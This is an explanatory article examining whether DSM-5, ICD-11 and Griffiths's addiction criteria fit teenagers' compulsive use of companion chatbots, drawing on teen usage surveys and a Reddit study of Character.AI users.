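# Do addiction criteria fit teenagers' compulsive use of companion chatbots?

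## Companion chatbots and the teenagers who use them

A companion chatbot is an AI product that people build or use for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support. It answers typed or spoken messages as a friend, partner, therapist or game character would. Crude versions go back to the 1960s, but the current ones date from the early 2020s, when language models became fluent enough to converse for hours. Teenagers took to them quickly, and some now report that they cannot stop using them. These teenagers, their parents and the press often call this an addiction.

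### How a conversation works

A companion chatbot is built on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a passage. The model has no fixed character of its own. The app gives it a stable one, called a persona, through a description in ordinary prose that includes a name, an age, a history, a way of talking and perhaps some sample lines.

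If a fifteen-year-old tells a chatbot playing a sarcastic vampire that her best friend ignored her at lunch, the app sends the model one long text containing the company's general instructions, the vampire's description, the recent conversation and her new message, in that order. The model computes a probability for each token that might come next, picks one partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. When the girl answers, the app sends the whole text again, now including the exchange about lunch.

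The vampire can refer back to lunch because the app keeps including the earlier messages about it in the text it sends to the model. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so older exchanges drop out unless the product stores them in some other way, as many now do. Because the model writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation, the reply also tends to keep the same mood, and a tender conversation makes a tender reply more probable. The procedure is the same for a vampire and a homework tutor, which makes it hard to separate "companion" products from other chatbots.

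### Dedicated products and general assistants

Some companies offer chatbots specifically for companionship. Character.AI users write their own characters or choose ones written by others, including fictional people, celebrities and anime figures. Michael Robb, a researcher who has surveyed teenagers for the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, describes it as the most popular companion platform among teens, though it barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025. CHAI is a similar phone app with many user-made characters. Replika starts each user with one companion, which they name, customize and talk to over months as a friend or romantic partner.

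Companies promote general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini for questions, writing and schoolwork rather than companionship, but teenagers can also ask ChatGPT to play a boyfriend or tell it about a bad day. In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), Arjun Sharda, a fifteen-year-old from Texas, described turning to ChatGPT for comfort when he was afraid of failing a chemistry test. He kept asking it, "Will I be OK? Will my GPA still be fine?"

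General assistants have far more teenage users than dedicated companion apps. Faverio and Sidoti (2025) reported in *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, for the Pew Research Center, that 59% of Americans aged 13 to 17 use ChatGPT and 9% use Character.ai. Using the same sample, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found in *How Teens Use and View AI* that 16% had used a chatbot for casual conversation. That is more than use Character.ai, so many of these conversations must happen elsewhere, probably on ChatGPT. Research that looks only at dedicated apps will miss them.

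### How common use is

The newest national figures come from Common Sense Media's (2026) media census, its first to include AI, which was published on 27 October 2026 and surveyed a representative sample of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), 77% of teenagers had used AI in their free time, and 47% did so at least weekly. Those who had used it the day before the survey reported about an hour of use. Yet only 11% of teenage users enjoyed it "a lot", the widest gap between use and enjoyment for any screen medium in the census. When researchers asked respondents which one platform they could not live without, 4% named ChatGPT, while 32% of teenagers named YouTube.

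These answers suggest that craving is not widespread. A small group could still feel a very strong pull towards a companion, because such a group would hardly change an average across all AI use.

More than half of the middle and high school students surveyed turn to AI when they feel sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed, according to *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026). The Jed Foundation, which works on suicide prevention, surveyed more than 5,500 students between October 2025 and April 2026. They came from 21 schools and districts that take part in its own programmes, so the sample is not nationally representative. The foundation's July preview (The Jed Foundation, 2026) reported emotional support and companionship separately, though headlines tend to merge them. Nearly 3 in 5 students had used AI when sad, stressed or lonely, while more than 1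 in 10 talked to it for companionship. The totals for any AI use also need some caution, since the preview gave 4 in 5 students and NPR reported 90% in October.

Pew's survey is older, from September and October 2025, but its method is strong. The polling firm Ipsos recruited 1,458 teenagers through their parents, who belong to a panel that Ipsos draws mainly by randomly sampling home addresses. Pew Research Center (2025) asked the teenagers whether they ever used an AI chatbot, naming ChatGPT, Copilot and Character.ai as examples, and 64% said they did. That figure counts users of homework helpers and role-play apps together.

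A few months earlier, Robb and Mann (2025) had reported in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, the figure that news reports repeat most often. Common Sense Media called this "mainstream teen behavior" in its press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025).

| What Americans aged 13 to 17 reported | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
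| Have used AI in free time | 77% | Youth AI Safety Institute |
| Use AI in free time at least weekly | 47% | Youth AI Safety Institute |
| Ever use any AI chatbot | 64% | Faverio and Sidoti |
| Use a chatbot daily | about 30% | Faverio and Sidoti |
| Have used a chatbot for casual conversation | 16% | McClain and colleagues |
| Have used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% | McClain and colleagues |
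| Have used an AI companion at least once | 72% | Robb and Mann |
| Use an AI companion a few times a month or more | 52% | Robb and Mann |
| Use an AI companion daily | 13% | Robb and Mann |

The table shows more teenagers having used a companion (72%) than using any chatbot at all (64%), which is impossible at face value because companions are a kind of chatbot. Part of the explanation is that the first figure includes teenagers who had tried a companion only once, while the second counts current use. The definition of a companion probably matters more. Common Sense Media told its respondents that the survey was not about homework helpers or tools that just answer questions, but its examples of what one can do with a companion included chatting about your day and getting a different perspective on something tough. A teenager who had once complained to ChatGPT about a teacher could reasonably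 answer yes. Pew asked about casual conversation as one use among several, and 16% reported it.

The 72% figure is nearly useless for studying addiction because it includes teenagers who tried a companion only once. The 13% who use one daily are a better starting point, though daily use alone is not a symptom. Pew's 9% for Character.ai comes to roughly 130 teenagers in its sample. If one in ten of them used it compulsively, that would be 13 people, too few for a national survey to describe confidently.

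Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March. It found that 67% used chatbots, as did 58% of those aged 9 to 12, although most of the popular chatbots officially don't allow users that young. Including other forms of AI, such as the summaries above search results, raised the overall figure to 86%.

### What teenagers want from the bots

Teenagers use chatbots mostly for amusement. Entertainment and curiosity about the technology were the leading reasons in Robb and Mann's survey, and 47% of Pew's teenagers had used chatbots for fun, about four times as many as had sought emotional support. Role-play is one form of this amusement, and boys seem to do more of it. In Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026), 40% of American boys and 23% of girls said they often role-play with chatbots, and 46%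 of boys and 33% of girls saw a chatbot as a potential friend.

A minority of young people use chatbots for emotional support, but the share is growing. The Washington Times (2026) reported on a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year before. Nelson Voice's *Study of nearly 40,000 Ontario students* similarly found that about one in five had used chatbots for emotional support.

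Some young people turn to a chatbot because they have no one else to talk to. The Jed Foundation's *AI Can Be a Bridge to Care* describes a national survey of people aged 13 to 24, of whom 12% had used generative AI for their mental health. Sixty-five percent cited having no one they trusted to confide in. Young people whose caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or who did not know that professional help was possible, were two to three times as likely to have turned to AI. Of those who had, 69% used tools that were not designed for mental health support.

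Others want to practice socializing. Among the AI users in Common Sense Media's March survey, 40% had rehearsed conversations or social skills with AI and 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems. Both uses were more common among children who often or sometimes felt lonely. Of these children, 45% had discussed their feelings with AI, compared with 31% of those who hardly ever felt lonely. These figures cannot show whether loneliness leads children to use chatbots or whether using chatbots makes them lonelier.

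Chatbots also appeal to teenagers by being agreeable. A teenager named Nair, explaining what had once drawn him to AI, told a reporter in a story that CBS News carried, "You are always right. You're always interesting." He had since decided to step back, after a friend let a chatbot write the text that ended a two-year relationship. The story also cited the 2025 companion survey, in which 31% of teenagers found their conversations with AI companions at least as satisfying as those with real friends. That figure alone doesn't show whether chatbots are replacing friends, which would be worrying, or whether teenagers often find their conversations with each other unsatisfying.

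### Why adolescence matters

Self-regulation, the capacity to stop or change course when tempted, is still developing in the teenage years. In a well-known account, the psychologist Laurence Steinberg and others proposed that sensitivity to reward rises around puberty, while the brain systems that restrain impulses mature slowly into the twenties. Critics consider this too simple and point out that adolescents often control themselves about as well as adults when calm, and differ mainly when emotions are strong. If anything, this correction makes the account more relevant to companion chatbots, because teenagers may use them when upset, such as at one in the morning after a quarrel.

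Adolescents are also working out who they are, which the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson considered the central task of adolescence. He thought young people do this partly by trying on roles, and a role-play bot is well suited to that. A fourteen-year-old girl can be brave, cruel or in love with another girl for an evening without her classmates finding out. It is much less clear whether this practice carries over to life among people, who adapt less readily than a bot does.

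First romantic interests begin in the same years. Crushes on singers and fictional heroes are an ordinary part of growing up and can fill a teenager's thoughts for months. Unlike the object of such a crush, a companion chatbot answers the teenager by name and at any hour. Preoccupation, constant checking for messages and misery at separation would look alarming on a list of symptoms, but they are also common among fifteen-year-olds in love.

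For these reasons, strong feelings about a chatbot are unsurprising at this age, and warning signs are harder to read. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 20% of children who used AI said that going without it for a month would be very or somewhat hard, as did 42% of daily users. The organization presented this as a sign of "AI dependency". But a teenager who relies on AI for algebra would give the same answer as one who has deleted and reinstalled a companion app five times. Only the second shows compulsive use, meaning use that a person repeatedly fails to limit despite wanting to. Earlier research by the same organization found that over two-thirds of 11- to 17-year-olds have trouble stopping once they start using technology, or use it to escape bad feelings. If answers like these were enough for a diagnosis, most American teenagers would already have one.

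## What gambling and gaming diagnoses require

Psychiatrists diagnose mental disorders using two manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders, now in its fifth edition (DSM-5), and the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases, now in its eleventh (ICD-11). Neither contains a disorder of chatbot use, according to Vasiliu's *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026), a research review. Both manuals recognize gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, a disorder in which impaired control over an activity other than drug use causes lasting harm. ICD-11 also recognizes gaming disorder, while DSM-5 includes "Internet gaming disorder" only among the conditions that need further study. Anyone who calls a teenager addicted to a chatbot is therefore applying criteria that psychiatrists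 wrote for gambling and video games.

### The two lists in DSM-5

Under DSM-5, a person has gambling disorder if gambling causes significant impairment or distress and at least four of nine criteria apply within twelve months. The American Psychiatric Association uses the list for adolescents as well as adults. The criteria are:

- needing to bet more and more money to get the same excitement (tolerance)
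- restlessness or irritability when trying to cut down or stop (withdrawal)
- repeated failed efforts to control, reduce or stop gambling
- frequent preoccupation with gambling
- gambling when distressed
- going back after a loss to win the money back ("chasing" losses)
- lying to hide the extent of the gambling
- endangering or losing an important relationship, job or educational opportunity
- relying on other people's money to get out of a desperate financial situation

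The American Psychiatric Association's proposed criteria for Internet gaming disorder also number nine, but a diagnosis requires five, again within a year and with significant impairment or distress. Seven of them match items on the gambling list. The other two, giving up other activities because of gaming and continuing to play despite the problems it causes, replace chasing losses and relying on other people's money. The proposal covers only games, not social media, smartphones or general internet use.

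### Why gambling and gaming joined the drug addictions

Gambling entered the manual in 1980, when DSM-III described it as a loss of control that disrupted personal, family or working life. The 1987 revision modelled the criteria on those for drug disorders, according to *Episodic and Binge Gambling*. For example, the criterion about ever larger bets was based on drug tolerance. The manual still classed gambling as an impulse-control disorder, alongside kleptomania and fire-setting, until 2013, when DSM-5 moved it to the chapter that covers alcohol and other drugs.

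The workgroup behind gambling disorder's move to the addictions chapter cited its overlap with drug disorders in causes, biology, accompanying illnesses and treatment, as Petry, Rehbein and colleagues explain in *An international consensus for assessing internet gaming disorder* (2014). Psychiatric News' *Gambling Disorder to Be Included in Addictions Chapter* gave similar reasons, stressing the brain circuits that respond to reward. Similar symptoms alone would have been weak evidence, since psychiatrists had copied some of the gambling criteria from drug disorders a quarter of a century earlier. The biological and treatment findings are stronger evidence because they depend less on how the criteria are worded.

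In *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions*, Vansteene, Poupon and colleagues (2026) checked the grouping against a much larger literature. They listed 75 factors that earlier reviews had examined in gambling disorder, from personality traits to brain measurements, and checked whether each was related to other conditions in the same way. Where data existed, agreement with gambling disorder averaged 92% for alcohol use disorder and 99% for gaming disorder, but only 69% of the factors had any data for gaming disorder.

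Those figures are impressive, but binge eating disorder reached 85% and work addiction 71%. The comparison also lacked a condition that almost no one considers an addiction, such as panic disorder, so it can't show how much of the agreement is specific to addictions. Many of the factors, such as other psychiatric illnesses, may accompany mental disorders in general. Vansteene and colleagues left out social media addiction because the term covers too many different things, and one could say the same of "chatbot addiction".

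Gaming got into DSM-5 on thinner evidence. The workgroup also considered shopping, exercise, work and general internet use, but it added only gaming, and placed it in the section for further research. It reviewed more than 250 publications, some of which reported seizures and deaths after people had played for days without adequate sleep or food. But these studies defined the problem in so many ways that estimates of its prevalence ran from under 1% to about 10%. Petry and colleagues, four of whom sat on the workgroup, acknowledge that the research "did not support specific diagnostic criteria". The workgroup took most of its nine criteria from one earlier report and worded them to parallel those for drugs and gambling.

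WHO went further and made gaming disorder a full diagnosis. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it based the decision on reviews of the evidence, a consensus of experts and the fact that clinics in many parts of the world were already treating people with the same problems. The demand for treatment shows that some people want help, but it doesn't establish whether addiction is the right name for what they have.

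Petry and colleagues also warn against using the gaming criteria for other behaviours unless researchers have separately established that the criteria and the threshold work for those behaviours. This warning applies to companion chatbots. Replacing "gaming" with "chatting" produces an untested list, so meeting five of its criteria does not establish that a teenager has a disorder.

### Meeting some criteria or all of them

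ICD-11 takes a different approach, with only three features of gaming disorder:

- impaired control over gaming, for example over when it starts, how often and how long it goes on, and when it stops
- increasing priority for gaming, to the point that it takes precedence over other interests and daily activities
- continuing or escalating despite negative consequences

A clinician must find all three. *Gaming disorder*, a guide for family doctors (Hadinata, Saunders and Stephens, 2026), reproduces the full requirements. The pattern must persist for an extended period, such as twelve months, though six may be enough in severe cases, and another mental disorder must not explain it better. Cravings, a need for more, and low mood or aggression after stopping are additional features that a patient may or may not have.

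WHO's public definition requires significant impairment in an important area of life, but its clinical requirements, as given in Hadinata and colleagues' guide, accept "significant distress or impairment". Under the clinical requirements, a teenager whose grades and friendships are intact could still qualify because of distress, but only if all three features are present.

DSM-5 doesn't require any particular symptom for a gaming diagnosis. All nine count equally as long as significant distress is present, as Przybylski, Weinstein and Murayama note in *Internet Gaming Disorder* (2017). Nine criteria, each either met or not, allow 512 combinations, and 256 of these reach the gaming threshold of five. The gambling threshold of four would admit another 126, for a total of 382.

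Two people who each meet five of the nine criteria have ten between them, so they must share at least one, but they may share only one. Two gamblers who each meet four can have the same diagnosis with no criterion in common. The rule treats all 382 qualifying combinations as the same disorder, although many must be rare because symptoms tend to occur together.

Suppose we apply the gaming criteria to two fifteen-year-olds, Ana and Beth, who each talk to a chatbot boyfriend. Ana thinks about it all day, is miserable when she can't reach it, wants longer and more intense conversations, hides them from her parents, and turns to it when she is sad. She meets five criteria, and her misery may well count as significant distress. Beth also turns to her chatbot when she is sad. She has repeatedly deleted the app and gone back to it, left the swimming team to have more time for it, kept chatting until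 four in the morning although she sleeps through lessons, and is about to repeat a school year. She also meets five criteria, but shares only one with Ana.

Beth would meet ICD-11's standard if her behavior continued long enough. Ana might simply be in love, and she wouldn't meet the standard because she has not lost control of anything or neglected anything.

A diagnosis that requires every feature will miss some people. A boy who has tried for months to stop but still does his homework and sees his friends may not qualify under ICD-11, though he plainly has a problem. DSM-5 lowered the gambling threshold from five criteria to four to reduce this kind of error. For companion chatbots, though, many of the DSM-5 items also describe a teenager with a crush, so false alarms seem the greater danger.

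### The components model

Much of the research on technology use starts from neither manual. It uses the components model of Mark Griffiths, a British psychologist, who lists six signs of any behavioural addiction:

- salience: the activity dominates a person's thoughts and behaviour
- mood modification: the person uses it to change how they feel
- tolerance: it takes more and more of the activity to get the same effect
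- withdrawal: unpleasant feelings follow when the person cuts down or stops
- conflict: the activity interferes with relationships, work, school or other interests
- relapse: the person tries to cut down and falls back into the old pattern

Griffiths regards a behaviour as an addiction only when all six components are present, which on paper makes his model stricter than the DSM-5 lists. Relapse and conflict are closest to ICD-11's impaired control and negative consequences. The other four mostly describe how strongly a person feels about the activity, and are the most likely to appear in someone who is merely devoted to it.

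Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, looked for these signs in 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. Reddit is open to both adults and teenagers. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described salience, 32% conflict, 23% relapse, 19% withdrawal and 14% mood modification. One person kept deleting and reinstalling the app, felt chest pain when doing anything else, and found relief only in chatting.

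That account is hard to dismiss as enthusiasm. However, Shen and colleagues don't list tolerance among the symptoms they report, even though Griffiths's model guided their coding, and fewer than a quarter of the entries mentioned relapse. People may leave out of a forum post what a clinical interview might uncover, so the true shares could be higher. But the researchers searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", then kept only people who said they had the problem, so the study can't show how common these signs are among users in general. Studies that apply the six components to teenagers' accounts have similar limits.

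The components can also fit behaviour that has a more ordinary explanation. *Does nose spray addiction exist?* applied them to people who overuse decongestant sprays and found all six. These sprays cause the nose to block up again as they wear off, and that alone could explain the craving, the rising doses and the failed attempts to stop. Similarly, a teenager may feel bad whenever she stops chatting with a chatbot because she is lonely again.

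### Translating the criteria into companion use

The two DSM-5 lists contain eleven different criteria between them. The table gives a plausible version of each for a companion chatbot. Some transfer easily, others could mean several things, and two have no clear counterpart.

| Criterion | List | What it might look like with a companion chatbot | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation | Both | Planning the next scene or conversation through most of the school day | Clear |
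| Failed attempts to stop or cut down | Both | Deleting the app, reinstalling it and regretting it, again and again | Clear |
| Giving up other activities | Gaming | Dropping a sport or no longer seeing friends in order to chat | Clear |
| Continuing despite problems | Gaming | Chatting through the night while knowing that it ruins the next day | Clear |
| Endangering or losing something important | Both | Failing a school year or losing a close friend because of the chats | Clear |
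| Withdrawal | Both | Feeling restless, low or irritable after trying to stop | Doubtful: may be missing someone |
| Tolerance | Both | Needing longer or more intense conversations for the same effect | Doubtful: may be a relationship growing closer |
| Deception | Both | Lying to parents about the time spent chatting | Doubtful: may be privacy |
| Relief from bad moods | Both | Turning to the chatbot when sad or anxious | Doubtful: is often the product's purpose |
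| Chasing losses | Gambling | None: the user has no stake to win back | No clear counterpart |
| Relying on other people's money | Gambling | None: a subscription rarely leads to financial ruin | No clear counterpart |

Chasing losses is the gambling criterion that most plainly doesn't fit chatbot use. Each loss gives a gambler more reason to go back and try to recover the money, and Vasiliu treats this pursuit of money as central to gambling. A user who asks a chatbot for another reply, hoping for a better one, may also be repeating an action for an uncertain reward, but a disappointing reply costs her almost nothing and asking again doesn't put her deeper in debt. Removing the two money-related items from the gambling list leaves seven, and no one has established how many of those should be enough for a diagnosis.

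The gaming criteria transfer more easily. Petry and colleagues explain what the workgroup meant by each one, and the meanings are narrower than in everyday usage. Preoccupation means thinking about games through the day, including when not playing. Withdrawal appears when someone can't start playing or is deliberately trying to stop, so a child's fury when a parent cuts the connection in the middle of a game doesn't count. Likewise, a teenager's screaming when her father takes her phone doesn't show withdrawal from her chatbot, though restlessness days later might.

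Tolerance is harder to apply to chatbots. For gaming, it means needing more play, more exciting games or better equipment to feel the same excitement. That need takes time to develop, whereas many people without a problem play for longer than they intended, and can do so the first time they pick up a game. Conversations with a companion chatbot tend to get longer and more intimate over the months, as do conversations between friends. To show tolerance, a researcher would need evidence that the old amount of chatting no longer has the effect it once had.

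Lying about use is weaker evidence of addiction in a teenager than in an adult. Petry and colleagues point out that adults living alone have less reason to hide their gaming than children living with their parents. Teenagers may also hide their use of a companion chatbot because of what the chats contain. A boy who has no trouble stopping may still hide a romantic role-play because it embarrasses him, or because he is gay and hasn't told his family.

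The criterion of using something to relieve bad moods probably produces the most false positives. Companies sell some companion chatbots as a source of comfort, so using one when sad is ordinary use. A sizeable minority of young people use chatbots this way.

The criteria with a clear counterpart in chatbot use are mostly about losing control and suffering harm, which are close to what ICD-11 requires. The doubtful criteria are mostly about feelings and secrecy, and a teenager with a happy but private attachment to a chatbot could meet all of them. This is a reason to prefer the ICD-11 approach for chatbots, even though WHO wrote it for games.

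### How to tell whether criteria are valid

Criteria adapted from gambling or gaming to chatbots can look sensible and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test or set of criteria measures the condition it names. For a "chatbot addiction" scale, this depends on whether high scorers have impaired control and lasting harm, or are mostly lonely, depressed or very fond of a character.

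Criteria have discriminant validity if they separate the condition from others that resemble it, such as depression, attachment or high involvement (intense, time-consuming engagement without impaired control or functional impairment). If scores on a chatbot scale rise and fall almost exactly with scores on a depression scale, the chatbot scale may just be measuring depression.

Predictive validity is how well a result forecasts what happens later. If teenagers who meet the criteria in September are no more likely than other heavy users to fail courses, lose sleep or seek help by June, their parents have learned little from the diagnosis. Predictive validity is harder to test because researchers have to follow the same people over time, and chatbots may change a lot in the meantime.

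Reliability is different from all of these, because it means only that a measure gives consistent results. For example, a bathroom scale that always adds five kilos is reliable, even though its readings are wrong.

*Reliability, Validity, and Classification Accuracy of the DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria* tested the criteria for gambling disorder on eight combined datasets, covering 3,247 people from Canada, the United States and Spain. The criteria satisfactorily separated patients at gambling clinics from people in the general community, and lowering the threshold from five criteria to four reduced the number of missed cases. Separating these groups is a fairly easy test, because people in treatment differ from the general public in many ways. A harder test would compare patients with people who gamble just as often without problems.

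For chatbots, even the easy version would require a group of teenagers in treatment for compulsive use. The harder version would be more useful, because the practical question is how to tell Beth from Ana rather than from a classmate who has never opened the app.

Many studies of new behavioural addictions take the criteria for drug disorders, rewrite them as statements about another activity and count the people who agree. Critics call this the "confirmatory approach". *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* also uses the term, and its title indicates that some of the recycled criteria fail when researchers check them. Vasiliu sees the same danger in the chatbot scales, several of which borrow items from work on smartphones or social media. If the items presuppose an addiction, a high score can't be independent evidence that the addiction exists.

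### Tests for admitting a new addiction

ICD-11 also has a residual category for addictive behaviours besides gambling and gaming, "other specified disorders due to addictive behaviours" (6C5Y), but it doesn't list which behaviours belong there. In *Which conditions should be considered as disorders*, Brand, Rumpf and colleagues (2020) proposed rules for deciding. They start with the three features of gaming disorder and significant impairment, which a clinician can check in an individual patient, and add three tests that the overall research on a behaviour should pass.

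*Clinical evidence of impairment.* Several studies, including some of people who seek treatment, must show that the behaviour damages daily life. The damage must come from this behaviour, not from another disorder or a wider range of problems.

*Theoretical fit.* Theories of addiction must explain the behaviour better than other theories do. Otherwise, the behaviour may be closer to an impulse-control or obsessive-compulsive disorder.

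*Evidence of mechanism.* Several kinds of data, such as interviews, surveys, experiments and, where available, brain or genetic studies, must suggest that the behaviour involves the same processes as known addictions. These include weak inhibition and strong reactions to cues, such as the sight of a bottle or a betting slip. A few studies with a new questionnaire are not enough.

Brand and colleagues applied the tests to three candidates. They judged that problematic pornography use and compulsive shopping fit the category. They found the case for social networks weaker, because most studies had used convenience samples (people who were easy to recruit) and had inferred harm from high questionnaire scores. Even so, they thought a clinician might use the code for a patient whose poorly controlled use of social networks was the main source of suffering and impairment. Their caution about social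 networks is more telling because they all work on addiction, and several had advised WHO or other bodies on it, which might incline them to accept new candidates.

Companion chatbots have a much shorter research record than social networks had in 2020. Vasiliu found at least seven questionnaires for problematic chatbot use, each with only a few studies behind it. He described the evidence as lacking clinical correlates and mostly cross-sectional, meaning that researchers had measured everyone only once. Chatbot use therefore does not yet meet the requirement for clinical impairment, although individual teenagers may well be impaired. It also does not meet the requirement for a mechanism, because several proposed links to the brain's reward system are still hypotheses.

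Theoretical fit is the most interesting of the three for companion chatbots, because attachment is a serious alternative to addiction as an explanation. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who had used ChatGPT to create five virtual lovers, all modelled on an idol of his. He spent about two hours a day with them, and his sleep and work suffered. Instead of agreeing on abstinence, he and his psychiatrist replaced the lovers with two characters who resembled caring sisters and ruled out love as a theme. He gradually improved over the next ten days. One adult's improvement over ten days proves very little, but he improved while still talking to a chatbot, which suggests that the kind of relationship may have mattered more than the chatting itself.

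Vasiliu suggests a provisional description of problematic use with four features: loss of control, functional impairment, emotional reliance on the chatbot, and continued use despite known harm. All but emotional reliance are close to ICD-11's requirements for gaming. Emotional reliance is also the feature that a lonely teenager with no other problem is most likely to have. A study that included it would need to show that it adds information beyond the other three, for instance by predicting which teenagers are still unable to stop a year later.

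## What teenagers say about their own compulsive use

Many teenagers on Reddit, a public forum where people write under invented names, say they have lost control of their chatbot use, as Beth has. Several research teams have collected these posts and compared them with the signs of behavioural addiction. The posts are convincing evidence that some teenagers use chatbots compulsively. They are weaker evidence that this use is an addiction, and they can't show how common compulsive use is.

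### A search for posts about addiction

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) draws on posts from the subreddit for Character.AI users, which has over 2.5 million members. The posts date from January 2023 to April 2025, when the app still allowed open-ended chat from the age of 13. The researchers searched for words such as "addict", "obsess", "attach" and "rely", and later added recurring terms such as "quit", "craving" and "unhealthy". After removing duplicates and deleted posts, they had 5,535 posts.

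Most Reddit accounts don't give an age, so the researchers used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, to judge from each text whether the writer was 13 to 17. The first author judged 100 of the posts separately, and the two sets of answers agreed with a kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The paper describes the writers as having disclosed their age, but the model could also rely on strong hints, such as references to school, so a few 18-year-olds may have been included. The model classified 497 posts as written by teenagers in this age range. The researchers then removed 179 of these by hand as irrelevant, which left 318 posts from 291 accounts.

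One researcher coded all 318 for the six components of Griffiths's model, discussing the definitions and inconsistencies with the rest of the team. But because only one person applied the final codes, nobody knows how often a second reader would have chosen the same ones.

### What the teenagers describe

Some of the posts are alarming. One teenager spent every break, every lunch hour and all their time at home on the app, and used to skip classes for it. Another remembered getting straight A's and felt they had lost the drive to do anything. A third gave up drawing and writing fan fiction because all of it was now going to "a soulless bot". A fifteen-year-old wanted to be living their life but kept reinstalling the app soon after trying to quit. The researchers paraphrased these posts to keep anyone from tracing the writers through a search engine, so the exact wording shouldn't be given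 much weight.

Other posts in the same sample are quite different. One teenager asks whether spending a lot of time on the app is really bad if it brings joy. Another keeps quiet about it for fear of being judged. Someone else made a father-figure bot and simply found comfort in it.

The table gives the count for every code under the six components. The counts add up to 394 for 318 posts, so some posts have more than one code. The last column contains a plainer description of what each code seems to mean, which is not from the study.

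| Component | Code | Posts | What it most directly describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Frustrated at being unable to stop | 60 | Impaired control |
| Conflict | Puts Character.AI before everything else | 40 | Neglect of other activities |
| Conflict | Worried that their use is a problem | 27 | Worry |
| Conflict | Ashamed of their use | 18 | Shame |
| Conflict | Has given up hobbies | 16 | Neglect of other activities |
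| Conflict | Family or friends are worried | 10 | Other people's worry |
| Salience | Attached to bots | 43 | Attachment |
| Salience | Persistent thoughts and urges | 30 | Preoccupation |
| Salience | Bots fill the place of people in hard times | 25 | Comfort |
| Salience | Losing relationships, more isolated | 24 | Harm to relationships |
| Salience | Treats the bot as a companion or real person | 22 | Attachment |
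| Withdrawal | Upset or frustrated with updates | 22 | Annoyance or loss |
| Withdrawal | Trying similar sites | 6 | Looking for a replacement |
| Withdrawal | Still thinking about it after quitting | 5 | Possible withdrawal |
| Tolerance | Use began innocently and grew | 13 | Growing use |
| Tolerance | Needs more use to be satisfied | 5 | Possible tolerance |
| Relapse | Quits and comes back | 15 | Impaired control |
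| Mood modification | Uses it to feel better | 13 | Comfort |

### Where the codes and the components part

Withdrawal is the criterion that most clearly doesn't fit. Two-thirds of the withdrawal codes are for teenagers upset about changes to the product, such as stricter filters or the removal of a favourite character. The gaming criteria count distress as withdrawal when someone is trying to stop gaming or is unable to start, and a teenager who complains that the bots have become dull is in neither situation. One who cries because a character has vanished comes closer, though that may be better described as grief. Only five posts describe thoughts about the bots after quitting, and the paper's main example, a teenager who felt they had abandoned their characters, could equally be guilt.

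Elsewhere in the study, seventeen posts give censorship as a reason for using the app less or leaving it, including one from a teenager who quit when the filter began to block even hugs. The analysis treats anger at an update as a sign of addiction in one part and as a reason for cutting back or quitting in another. Both may be true of different people, so such anger can't help decide who is addicted.

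The evidence for tolerance is little better. Thirteen of the 18 tolerance codes are for use that began casually and grew, which is also how most hobbies and friendships begin. Tolerance requires that the old amount of chatting no longer has the desired effect. One teenager reports 89 hours of screen time in a week, but a single total can't show an increase. Another went from occasional to daily use while sinking into depression, and the depression may explain the change.

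Mood modification looks rare only because of how the researchers divided up the codes. They counted 39 posts in which teenagers used the app to cope with stress or distress, but put these under reasons for starting. They put another 25, about bots taking the place of people in hard times, under salience. The largest salience code, attachment to bots, isn't quite salience either, since a teenager can be attached to a bot without thinking about it all day.

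The codes closest to compulsive use are frustration at being unable to stop (60 posts) and relapse (15). Together they cover at most 75 posts, just under a quarter of the sample. Some of the other writers probably had the same trouble but didn't mention it. Still, the researchers found all these posts by searching for words like "addict" and "quit", so one might have expected a larger share.

Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots*, the press statement about the study, stresses that the posts contained evidence of all six components. That is true of the 318 posts taken together, but Griffiths requires all six in the same person. Only 13 posts received the mood modification code, so at most 13 can have received all six.

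The first author, Matt Namvarpour, argues in the same statement that the conflict, withdrawal and relapse in the posts suggest "more than just frequent or enthusiastic use". He is surely right about the teenager who skipped classes and the one who kept reinstalling the app, but the claim is too strong for the sample as a whole, because many of the codes would also fit an enthusiastic user.

### Searching for addiction and finding it

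Searching for "addict" and "quit" finds people who write about addiction and quitting. It can't show what share of teenage users have a problem, because users who are content, or who stop without difficulty, have little reason to post about dependence. The relative sizes of the codes are also suspect, because "attach" and "obsess" were search terms, and attachment and obsessive use were the two largest codes under salience.

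The method can't test the components model either, because the coder looked for the six components in posts chosen for their talk of dependence and had no rival set of codes, such as one based on attachment, to apply to the same posts. Namvarpour and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have oversimplified what the teenagers felt. They recommend comparing it with attachment theory and with work on parasocial bonds, the one-sided relationships people form with celebrities and fictional characters. A fairer test would add posts by equally heavy users who report no problem, hide from the coders which posts are which, and check whether the six components distinguish the two groups.

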